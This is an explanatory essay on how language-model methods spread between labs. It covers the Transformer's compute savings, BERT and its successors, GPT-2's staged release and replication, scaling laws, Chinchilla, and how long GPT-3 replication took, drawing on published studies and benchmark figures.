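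A simpler reason the head start was weak is that Google had published the design and the code, and the first experiments were cheap. Its remaining advantage was some months of experience. Secrecy might have prolonged the lead, but other researchers were close. Vaswani and colleagues cite several groups that had already used self-attention for tasks such as reading comprehension and summarisation, and ByteNet and ConvS2S were other attempts to reduce sequential computation. As with GANs, much of the idea had been in print for a long time. The Wikipedia article *Attention Is All You Need* describes a network from 1992 that researchers later proved equivalent to a simplified Transformer.

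### How much compute the Transformer saves

Researchers measure the value of a method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. If an LSTM needs 10^18 FLOP to reach a given error and a Transformer needs 10^17, the Transformer's gain is 10. The error is usually the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token in a text.

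Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated gains from published results for 231 models. They started from a scaling law for the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters (its weights) trained on *D* tokens:

*L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

*E* is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and token more effective at a steady yearly rate, and fitted that rate to the data. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, this compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold, while the compute that developers used grew about a millionfold.

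Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer brought a 7.2-fold gain, or nearly two years of ordinary progress, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Their approach assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, and it cannot separate better algorithms from better data. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, Ho accepts that correcting the assumption about laboratories could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

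Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find where the 22,000 came from by experiment. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* appeared in November 2025, and the figures here are from a later revision. They began with ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a model and measure the difference. On a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, most changes gave a gain below 2:

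- A newer activation function, the formula inside each unit, gave 1.17.
- A newer way of marking word positions gave 1.44.
- Moving normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers in each layer within a steady range, to an earlier point in the layer gave 1.87, and simplifying it gave 1.09.
- The optimiser Adam, a rule for adjusting the weights, gave 1.67 over a simpler rule.

The gains also overlapped. If the separate gains multiplied, undoing four of the changes made since 2017 should have caused a 3.55-fold loss, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted gain of 21.7-fold, while the measured gain was 7.9-fold. At this scale, the small improvements could not together produce a gain in the thousands.

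The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size. The avoidable part of the loss fell in proportion to *C*^−0.067 for LSTMs and *C*^−0.093 for Transformers, where *C* is compute. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the avoidable loss by about 14% in an LSTM and 19% in a Transformer. The Transformer's gain, meaning the ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute at equal loss, grows roughly as *C*^0.28, where *C* is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in *C*.

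The measured gain was 7.9 at one loss threshold and 29 at a lower, harder one. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77. By contrast, a modern Transformer's advantage over a 2017-style one barely changed with size.

At 2023 levels of compute, the extrapolation gives a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. Two innovations account for 88% of this, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, contributes a factor of 3.7. It corrected an earlier OpenAI scaling law that had led developers to put too much of their compute into larger models and too little into more training data.

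### How far small experiments can be trusted

The figures of 77 and 3,360 are both extrapolations, and the second is a very long one. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped below 10^18 FLOP, or 10^17 for LSTMs, while the conclusions extend several orders of magnitude further. Small errors in the exponents greatly change the results over such a range. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two big innovations still made up most of the gain in each case, so that finding is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

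Unequal tuning may also have favored the Transformer. Lucic and colleagues found that extra tuning could make up for a worse method in GANs, and researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap. Other features of the experiment probably work against the Transformer. The training texts were only 128 tokens long, so it had little chance to use its strength at linking distant words. Counting FLOP also leaves out its original selling point, which is that it does the same arithmetic faster on parallel chips.

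The list of innovations is incomplete too. Gundlach and colleagues used a published estimate of 2 for the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20, both growing with compute. If those studies are right, mixture-of-experts is another large, scale-dependent innovation.

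Better data may matter more than any of the smaller changes in design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of published model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and the newer recipes 3.7. All the recipes were Transformers, so the smaller gain from recipes fits with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that changes after 2017 saved little compute at small scale. But Patel and Han think later designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, and a test on small models cannot detect that benefit. They also suspect that careful filtering of data helps large models less than small ones.

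### Rare jumps, and who gains from them

If these results hold even approximately, large jumps in method are rare. A laboratory that keeps an ordinary improvement secret gains perhaps a few tens of per cent in efficiency, which rivals can match with a somewhat larger budget or other improvements. Keeping an advance as large as the Transformer secret would give a larger advantage. There have been very few advances of that size since 2017, so there is little basis for predicting when the next will come or who will find it.

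Although everyone could read the Transformer paper, only developers with a great deal of compute could get most of the benefit, because the gain grows with compute. A fixed gain would have helped a university and Google in the same proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations they considered give a combined gain of only about 20 times at 10^16 FLOP, compared with 3,360 times at 2023's frontier compute budgets.

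The same pattern affects whether a laboratory could keep such a method secret. A major innovation is hard to overlook at large scale, but at small scale it may look like a minor improvement, or even a step backwards, so groups with little compute could easily miss it. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a very poor version would be perhaps 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one, and that someone would soon notice. The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning is sound for rivals that can run large experiments and are willing to try unfamiliar designs. A laboratory that hid such a method could therefore expect to keep it from universities and small companies for much longer than from its richest competitors.

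## Transfer learning and BERT, 2018

The Transformer was a better network for language, but in 2017 developers still trained most of a network from scratch for every task, often on a few thousand hand-labelled examples. During 2018 four groups showed that a network trained once on ordinary text could serve as the starting point for nearly all of these tasks. The most successful version was Google's BERT. Google released its code and weights within weeks, and by the following spring a rival had overtaken BERT on the main language test.

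### From photographs to text

Transfer learning means using what a network has learned on one task as a starting point for another. It was routine in image recognition well before 2018. Developers took a network that could classify ImageNet's photographs, replaced its last layer and fine-tuned it on a new collection of pictures. The early layers had already learned about edges and shapes, which was useful for almost any picture, so the network needed few new examples. *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, a 2018 essay in The Gradient by the researcher Sebastian Ruder, cites a study that got good results with as few as one positive example per category.

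Language researchers had a weaker version of this. Since 2013 they had used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that programs such as word2vec learn from raw text. Words with similar uses get similar numbers. These vectors filled only the first layer of a network, which Ruder compares to giving an image network its edge detectors and nothing else. A word also had the same vector in every sentence, even if it had two meanings, as "bank" does.

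To pretrain the remaining layers, researchers needed a task as broad as ImageNet. Ruder argues for language modelling, or predicting the next word. To continue "The service was poor, but the food was", a network has to get the grammar right and recognise that "but" signals a contrast. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015), Dai and Le had already pretrained an LSTM this way and then fine-tuned it, but their method needed millions of documents of the same kind as the task's.

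### Four models in ten months

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, argued that the idea of fine-tuning language models was sound but researchers had not known how to train them. Fine-tuning on a small data set tended to erase what the network had learned in pretraining. Their method, ULMFiT, pretrains an LSTM on 103 million words of Wikipedia, continues training it on text of the target kind, such as film reviews, and finally trains a classifier. To preserve the earlier learning, each layer gets a learning rate 2.6 times smaller than the layer above it, and in the last stage the layers start training one at a time, from the top down.

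With 100 labelled film reviews, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. With 50,000 unlabelled reviews as well, it matched one trained on a hundred times as many. Howard and Ruder posted the ULMFiT paper in January 2018, and the code and pretrained models followed on May 15 with the blog post *Introducing state of the art text classification with universal language models* (2018).

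ELMo, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, gave each word a vector that depends on the whole sentence. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, trained LSTMs to predict text both forwards and backwards and then combined their layers:

*ELMo_k = γ Σ_j s_j h_(k,j)*

Here *h_(k,j)* is the vector for word *k* in layer *j*, the weights *s_j* add up to 1, and *γ* scales the result. Training on a new task adjusts only *s_j*, *γ* and a separate network for that task, which takes these vectors as input. Adding ELMo to an existing question-answering program raised its score on SQuAD, a reading test, from 81.1 to 85.8. ELMo set new records on all six tasks that Peters and colleagues tried, but each task still needed its own specially designed network.

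OpenAI removed that requirement in June 2018 with the first GPT. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, lead author Alec Radford, who had earlier helped to design DCGAN, Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a Transformer. They pretrained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned the whole network for each task, adding almost nothing to it. The model beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 data sets. Pretraining took a month on eight GPUs, and OpenAI released the model so that others would not have to repeat it.

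GPT predicts each word only from the words to its left. In October, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) showed in *BERT* how to pretrain a Transformer using the context on both sides of a word.

Most of this work openly built on published research. OpenAI wrote that GPT "extends ULMFiT" and builds on Dai and Le. In *Open Sourcing BERT*, Devlin and Chang (2018) name all of these predecessors, and the BERT team kept its design as close to GPT's as possible to make the comparison fair. ELMo and ULMFiT come closest to independent discovery, although both groups knew Dai and Le's work. ELMo was on SQuAD's leaderboard by November 17, 2017, about two months before Howard and Ruder posted the ULMFiT paper, and the two methods differ in how they transfer what they have learned.

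Kenton Lee co-authored ELMo at the University of Washington and then BERT at Google. He presumably brought useful experience, but Google could have learned the method without him, since ELMo's paper, code and weights were public.

### How BERT trains

A network that uses both sides of a word can't train by ordinary next-word prediction. After a few layers, information about the word to be predicted would reach its own position through its neighbours, and the network could simply copy the answer. BERT therefore hides some words and predicts them from the rest. Take Devlin and colleagues' own example, "my dog is hairy", as part of a longer text:

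1. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random. Suppose "hairy" is one of them.
2. In 80% of such cases it puts a special mask token in the word's place, which gives "my dog is ___". In 10% it puts in a random word, as in "my dog is apple". In the remaining 10% it leaves "hairy" alone.
3. BERT calculates a vector for that position, using attention to all the other tokens, and turns it into a probability for each of the 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Suppose "hairy" gets 0.2.
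4. The loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. The program adjusts the weights to make "hairy" more likely. If its probability rises to 0.3, the loss falls to 1.20.

In pre-training, BERT predicts about 77 of the tokens in a 512-token input. About 61 of these are replaced with masks, 8 are replaced with random words and 8 are left unchanged. The mixture is used because the mask token never occurs in fine-tuning. Since any ordinary word might be a wrong one, BERT has to compute a useful vector for every position, not only for the masks. But the mixture made little difference to fine-tuning. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT scored 84.2% with it and 84.3% with masks alone.

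BERT also trains on next-sentence prediction. Half the time, its input is two passages that follow each other in a document, such as "the man went to the store" and "he bought a gallon of milk". The other half of the time, the second passage is a random one, such as "penguins are flightless birds". BERT learns to tell the two cases apart, which Devlin and colleagues expected to help with tasks about pairs of sentences. The total loss is the sum of the losses on the two training tasks.

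Fine-tuning needs very little that is new. In SQuAD the answer to a question is a stretch of words in a passage, so BERT learns just two extra vectors, *S* for the start and *E* for the end. If *T_i* is BERT's final vector for word *i*, the probability that the answer starts there is

*P_i = e^(S·T_i) / Σ_j e^(S·T_j)*

and the end works the same way with *E*. In the larger version of BERT, these two vectors add 2,048 numbers to 340 million. Pretraining that version took four days on 64 of Google's chips, while fine-tuning for any of the tasks in the paper took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, the unit in which Google rents out those chips.

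### BERT's scores

GLUE averages a program's scores on nine language tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. In SQuAD, the program answers questions about a passage, and its F1 score measures the overlap between its answers and human ones. SQuAD's second version adds questions that the passage does not answer.

| Test | Previous best | BERT | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
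| GLUE | 72.8 (GPT) | 80.5 | 87.1 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 91.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 78.0 | 83.1 | 89.5 |

The 93.2 came from combining seven BERT models that were also trained on another set of questions. A single model with the same extra training scored 91.8, barely above the old record. The gains on GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 are more impressive.

Devlin and colleagues tested the benefit of two-sided context by training a smaller BERT from left to right, as GPT does, on the same data. When neither version used next-sentence prediction, left-to-right training lowered F1 on SQuAD 1.1 from 87.9 to 77.8, but lowered the MNLI score by only 1.8 points. SQuAD probably overstates the general benefit, because a model that has to mark an answer without seeing the words after it is at an obvious disadvantage.

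### The race after the release

Google released BERT's code and weights in the week of November 2, 2018, so anyone could start from the pretrained model. Several groups did, and the table lists some of the leading GLUE scores that followed.

| Date | Model | Developer | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT | OpenAI | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 80.5 |
| May 24, 2019 | BigBird | Microsoft | 83.9 |
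| Early July 2019 | XLNet | Carnegie Mellon and Google | 88.4 |
| July 25, 2019 | RoBERTa | Facebook and the University of Washington | 88.5 |

BigBird improved BERT's fine-tuning by training on several tasks jointly. *XLNet* (2019) introduced a new pretraining objective, in which the model predicts the words of a text in a random order. Google co-wrote that paper, so it was still competing. RoBERTa scored a tenth of a point higher than XLNet, which is effectively a tie.

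XLNet and RoBERTa both beat the human score of 87.1 little more than a year after GLUE's launch. But that score understates how well people can do the tasks. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, got it by taking the majority vote of five crowdworkers, who had practised each task on only 20 examples, while BERT had up to 393,000 training examples per task. The workers did worse than BERT on a task about duplicate questions, apparently because nobody could write short instructions that matched the official labels. When Nangia and Bowman counted only examples on which all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 and BERT 83.5. With no more than 500 training examples per task, BERT's overall GLUE score fell to 68.5.

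Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, responded with eight harder tasks. When the test launched in May 2019, BERT scored 69.0 against 89.8 for people, and Wang and colleagues expected the gaps to be hard to close. Google's T5 reached 88.9 that October. In the first week of January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 and an entry from Google scored 90.2, so two companies passed the human score within days of each other, about 20 months after the test appeared. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that SuperGLUE's human baselines are unreliable too. That is a good reason to doubt that the models understood language better than people, but it matters less for measuring one developer's lead over another, because all the models were scored on the same test.

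### An undertrained model

Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) began *RoBERTa* as an attempt to replicate BERT. They rebuilt the smaller version of BERT from its description, and their model scored within 0.3 points of the original on two tests and two points higher on SQuAD 2.0. They then varied the training procedure but kept the architecture the same, and found that BERT had been "significantly undertrained".

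Some of their changes required no extra computing. Devlin and colleagues had updated the weights after every 256 sequences. Updating them after about every 2,000 instead produced a better model with the same amount of computing. Next-sentence prediction proved unnecessary, although the BERT team had found that removing it made the model worse. Liu and colleagues suspect that the BERT team removed the task but kept feeding the model pairs of separate passages. Liu and colleagues also chose new words to mask each time a text came up, whereas the original code had reused ten fixed patterns.

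The larger gains came from more training. The table shows results for the large versions of the models. The number of sequences is the number of training steps times the batch size.

| Model | Training text | Sequences processed (millions) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Books and Wikipedia | 256 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| XLNet | Books and Wikipedia | 256 | 87.8 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | Books and Wikipedia | 800 | 87.3 | 89.0 |
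| RoBERTa | Ten times as much text | 800 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| RoBERTa | Ten times as much text | 4,000 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| XLNet | Nearly ten times as much text | 1,000 | 88.8 | 89.8 |

RoBERTa scored 7.6 points higher than BERT on SQuAD 2.0, and it gained 5.5 of those points without any new training text. It still used more compute than BERT for that gain, because it processed three times as many sequences, all at full length, while BERT had trained on short ones for 90% of its steps.

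Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT's objective was still competitive, and that the gains in recent papers might come from "mundane details" such as the amount of data and the training time. Lucic and colleagues had found much the same about GAN losses two years earlier. But XLNet's first result is hard to explain by data or training time. Trained on the same text as BERT and the same number of sequences, it scored six points higher on SQuAD 2.0 and came close to a RoBERTa model that had processed three times as many sequences. Its objective, or some other part of its design, seems to have helped.

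Google does not appear to have held back any know-how from its BERT paper. The paper gave the batch size, the learning rate and the number of steps. It also reported that doubling the training from 500,000 to a million steps had added almost a point on MNLI, a hint that more training might improve the model further. Google had not fully worked out how to train BERT, and within nine months Facebook understood how to train it better than Google had. A laboratory that publishes a method can lose its lead in know-how this way, but it also gets the improvements back if its rival publishes too, as Facebook did.

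Acting on the hint was expensive. The first large RoBERTa run used 1,024 GPUs for about a day, and the longest had five times as many steps. Devlin and Chang had likewise called Google's own chips the "missing piece" behind BERT, because the chips let the team experiment quickly. By 2019 universities could easily fine-tune these models, but few could have found out on their own that BERT needed more training.

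### What Google got in return

On October 25, 2019, Google announced that it was using BERT in its search engine (Abril, 2019, *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How*). By then BERT had trailed the leading score on GLUE for at least five months. Google wrote in *Understanding searches better than ever before* that BERT would help rank the results for one in ten English-language searches in the United States, and it called the change its biggest step forward in search in five years. For example, the old system had missed the importance of "to" in the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil.

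Rivals who downloaded BERT still lacked Google's users and the specialised chips on which Google ran the heaviest models for search. Google therefore gave up little by publishing, and the release also advertised its chips to customers. Publishing would look less attractive to a company whose only product was the model.

Every follower had started from Google's paper, code or weights, so secrecy would probably have delayed them. The delay might have been short, because GPT was already public, researchers had trained LSTMs in 2016 to predict a word from the words on both sides, and Devlin and Chang wrote that masking had "been around for a very long time".

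Models like BERT are still used for search and classification, where a small, fast model is often enough. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, by Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, introduced ModernBERT in December 2024. The model was trained on 2 trillion tokens and takes inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, 16 times BERT's limit. The team dropped next-sentence prediction and masked 30% of the tokens, because later research had found BERT's 15% too low. Two small companies, Answer.AI and LightOn, did much of the work, and Jeremy Howard of ULMFiT was a co-author. By then, the largest laboratories had put most of their effort into models that generate text, the line that began with GPT.

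## GPT-2 and GPT-3: withholding models built by published methods, 2019–2022

Google gave BERT away, but OpenAI published the methods behind GPT-2 and GPT-3 and withheld the models, GPT-2 for nine months and GPT-3 indefinitely. Two students rebuilt GPT-2 within about six months. GPT-3 cost hundreds of times as much to train, and Meta's open replica came 23 months later. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 after only seven months but did not announce it for another year.

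### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), a blog post of February 14, announced GPT-2. Like the first GPT, it was a Transformer trained to predict the next word, but it had more than ten times as many parameters (1.5 billion) and more than ten times as much training data (8 million web pages). To find pages that people thought worth reading, OpenAI collected links from the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three points from users. Without any fine-tuning, GPT-2 set records on several language tests. It could also continue almost any opening for a page or more, though it usually needed a few tries to do this well and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

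OpenAI released a technical paper, code for generating text, and a version of the model 8% of the full size, MIT Technology Review reported. It withheld the full weights, the training code and the data set. It said it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. The fear had some basis, since in a test by Cornell University researchers, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

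OpenAI never expected to keep the model exclusive, and acknowledged in the first announcement that other researchers could reproduce and publish the work. It wanted to limit how many could do so at first and give the field time to discuss what such models might do. In May it began releasing larger versions in stages.

| 2019 | Largest version released | Progress elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
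| May | 355 million | The University of Washington and the Allen Institute present Grover, a similar model |
| August | 774 million | NVIDIA trains a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters |
| November | 1.5 billion (full size) | Others have already released larger models |

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had released a full-sized copy. Some held back by choice. Grover's developers kept their large versions private at first, the software company Hugging Face decided against releasing a large GPT-2, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator. The wait for a public model therefore partly reflected other developers' restraint, which makes it a weaker measure of how hard GPT-2 was to build.

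When OpenAI released the full model in November, it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Releasing it also seemed to add little risk, because people rated the credibility of its text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already available.

### Two students and $50,000

The decision to withhold GPT-2 irritated many researchers. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an item in the newsletter of the education company deeplearning.ai, argued that nobody could replicate the results without the code and detailed training information, but also reported that two students had done so.

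In *OpenGPT-2*, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues describe how they replicated GPT-2. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling. They took Grover's code, changed its training objective to match GPT-2's, and left most of the hyperparameters alone. They followed OpenAI's description of the data, collecting popular links from Reddit and removing duplicates, very short documents and text in other languages. OpenAI had given few details of how it cleaned its data, and the students tried unsuccessfully to ask. Their model still reached perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most test sets. (Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) The training run would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google donated the computing.

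Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy made sense only if such models were hard to copy, which they evidently were not. They also thought defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text. OpenAI's experience only partly supports this. The company fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect GPT-2's output and caught about 95% of it, a rate it considered too low to rely on without other evidence.

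The students had help from a university group, which had written most of their code, and from OpenAI, which had released the program that splits text into tokens. Others struggled to run the tools. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, by another independent developer, praises the power of Google's chips and software but calls the documentation "Kafkaesque". Still, two beginners got past these obstacles within six months, and more experienced groups had done so earlier. OpenAI's restraint allowed some time for discussion, and other developers imitated it, but it would not have protected a business.

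Almost anyone could now afford to train a model that performs as well as GPT-2. OpenAI's original run used 32 of Google's chips for a week, which would have cost about $43,000. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests with a three-hour run that cost about $73. By March a run cost $48, according to the public code project *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025). The biggest saving over those weeks came from a better data set, which cut the training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. Costs have fallen since 2019 partly because chips are cheaper and faster, and partly because methods and data have improved.

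Much of this know-how is public. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied an open contest to train a model as good as the smallest GPT-2 in the least time. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Each record came with its code. One of the new ideas, an optimiser called Muon, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

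### A formula for the returns to scale

GPT-2 was better than GPT mainly because it was bigger. Before spending millions on something bigger still, OpenAI needed to know whether the improvement would continue. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, addressed that question in January 2020. They trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along smooth curves:

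*L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076*

*L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095*

*L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050*

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *C* the compute, in units of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which is what a machine performing 10^15 operations a second does in a day. Each formula applies when the other quantities are not limiting the model's performance. Doubling the parameters, for example, lowers the loss by about 5%.

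The formulas make it possible to estimate a model's loss before training it. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented that May, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

1. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed 6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.
2. Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 gives *C* ≈ 3,650.
3. The predicted loss is (3.1 × 10^8 / 3,650)^0.050, or about 1.76.

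A loss of 1.76 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of *e*^−1.76, or 17%. With a hundredth of the compute, the predicted loss is 2.22 and the probability 11%. The forecast is slightly optimistic because the formula assumes that compute is divided between model size and data in the best possible way.

A hundredfold increase in compute may improve a model more than the rise from 11% to 17% suggests. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that its smooth decline could hide sudden changes in what a model can do. A laboratory could therefore forecast the loss fairly well but still had to guess how useful the model would be.

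"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that the shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This made the result hard to keep exclusive, because a rival needed only a standard Transformer and more compute to benefit from it.

### What Chinchilla corrected

Kaplan and colleagues also used their measurements to recommend how to use a growing compute budget. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that this seems at odds with the formulas, in which the exponent for data is larger than the one for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' explanation was that larger models learn more from each token, so stopping their training early makes better use of compute.

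They pointed out that their recommendation led to a contradiction. One of their results showed that data had to grow as *C*^0.54 to avoid overfitting, where a model memorises its training text instead of learning general patterns. Under their recommendation, data would grow only as about *C*^0.27. They calculated that the formulas would have to break down by about *C* = 10,000, give or take a factor of ten, and described this point as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3 came within a factor of three of that value a few months later.

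In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind worked out what had gone wrong. They trained more than 400 models and estimated in three ways how best to divide compute between model size and data. All three suggested that the two should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute should go to a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times as much data.

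The earlier error came largely from the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Developers normally lower it over the course of a run, and the model improves as they do. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule of the same length for every model and took their results for shorter training from partway through, when the learning rate was still high. This made shorter training look worse than it would have with a schedule matched to its length. Many of the models were also very small.

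DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier language model, Gopher. MMLU is a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.6% |

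Chinchilla beat a model four times its size and took less compute to run. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model as large as GPT-3 should have trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as GPT-3 did. They had only two large runs to compare, so the exact amount of data needed is less certain than the need for more. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate their analysis, cites later work that found the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality data.

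For two years, most large developers had trained models that were too big for their data, partly because they followed OpenAI's published advice. As with BERT, a rival, this time DeepMind, found an improvement that OpenAI had missed. Rethink Priorities estimates that Chinchilla's rule cut the compute needed for a model like GPT-3 to about a third. DeepMind could have kept the rule to itself for a while, but published it.

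### What OpenAI knew first

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 had about ten times as many parameters as the largest comparable model until then, which had 17 billion. It could do a new task after reading a few examples in its prompt, typically 10 to 100, without any change to its weights. A user who wanted a sentence translated could give it some other sentences with their translations, followed by the new sentence. This ability improved quickly as models got larger.

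OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture and hyperparameters, but not its weights or training software. Customers could use the model only through OpenAI's service.

None of the ingredients was unique to OpenAI. Google had invented the Transformer, made its own chips, had many experienced engineers, and had already trained the 11-billion-parameter T5. In his Rethink Priorities study of how GPT-3-like models spread, Ben Cottier concluded that Google and DeepMind mainly lacked knowledge of how useful such a model would be and how predictably scale would improve it. Once they knew this, they could supply the rest themselves.

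This kind of advantage is very hard to use without losing it. OpenAI could hide a training trick inside a product, but selling access to GPT-3 showed every rival that a much larger language model was worth building. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor in speeding up the groups that followed, ahead of donated compute and open-source training software. OpenAI had also published the scaling formulas four months before the GPT-3 paper, so a rival could estimate the benefit of scaling further.

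### Seven months, or twenty-three

In 2022, Cottier studied nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts. DeepMind was the first to surpass GPT-3, with Gopher. Gopher's documentation dates the model to December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but DeepMind didn't announce it until December 2021. Anyone who relied on announcements would have overestimated OpenAI's lead by a year.

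However, OpenAI had also waited to publish. Cottier estimates that it could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier. If so, DeepMind was closer to a year behind in development, even though it finished Gopher only seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out.

Smaller and poorer groups waited much longer for a model they could run themselves. Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, and *OPT* (2022) describes it in unusual detail. Meta published the training code and its engineers' logbook from the training run, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. That summer an international project called BigScience released BLOOM, a multilingual model of similar size, which anyone could download. French research agencies had provided €3 million to train it on a public supercomputer.

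Neither model was clearly better than GPT-3. In mid-November 2022, almost two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could yet freely download a model that was clearly better.

### Compute first, expertise second

Training became much cheaper over those two years. Cottier's estimates, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets, show by how much:

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
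|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The interval for GPT-3's final run is wide, and the $4.6 million that Pilz and colleagues cite is just below its lower end. Meta had better public software and newer NVIDIA chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had. Electricity use also fell, though by less than the cost. According to *BLOOM* (2022), training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, compared with 324 for OPT-175B and 433 for BLOOM.

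The totals in the middle row matter more to a developer trying to follow, who has to pay for mistakes as well as for the successful run. They explain why Cottier ranks access to compute as the biggest obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, followed by machine learning and engineering expertise. Data and algorithmic ideas were not serious bottlenecks, because data cost far less than compute and most of the ideas were public. He estimates that the average project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with an interval from 3 to 81. Salaries understate the value of expertise, though, because a company may be unable to hire the right people at any reasonable price.

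Expertise and compute can partly replace each other. Cottier estimates that only the best three to seven laboratories had the skill and hardware to replicate GPT-3 in 2022 on a total compute budget of about $2 million, because that would pay for almost no failed runs. With about $10 million, four people with a combined two years of relevant experience might manage it.

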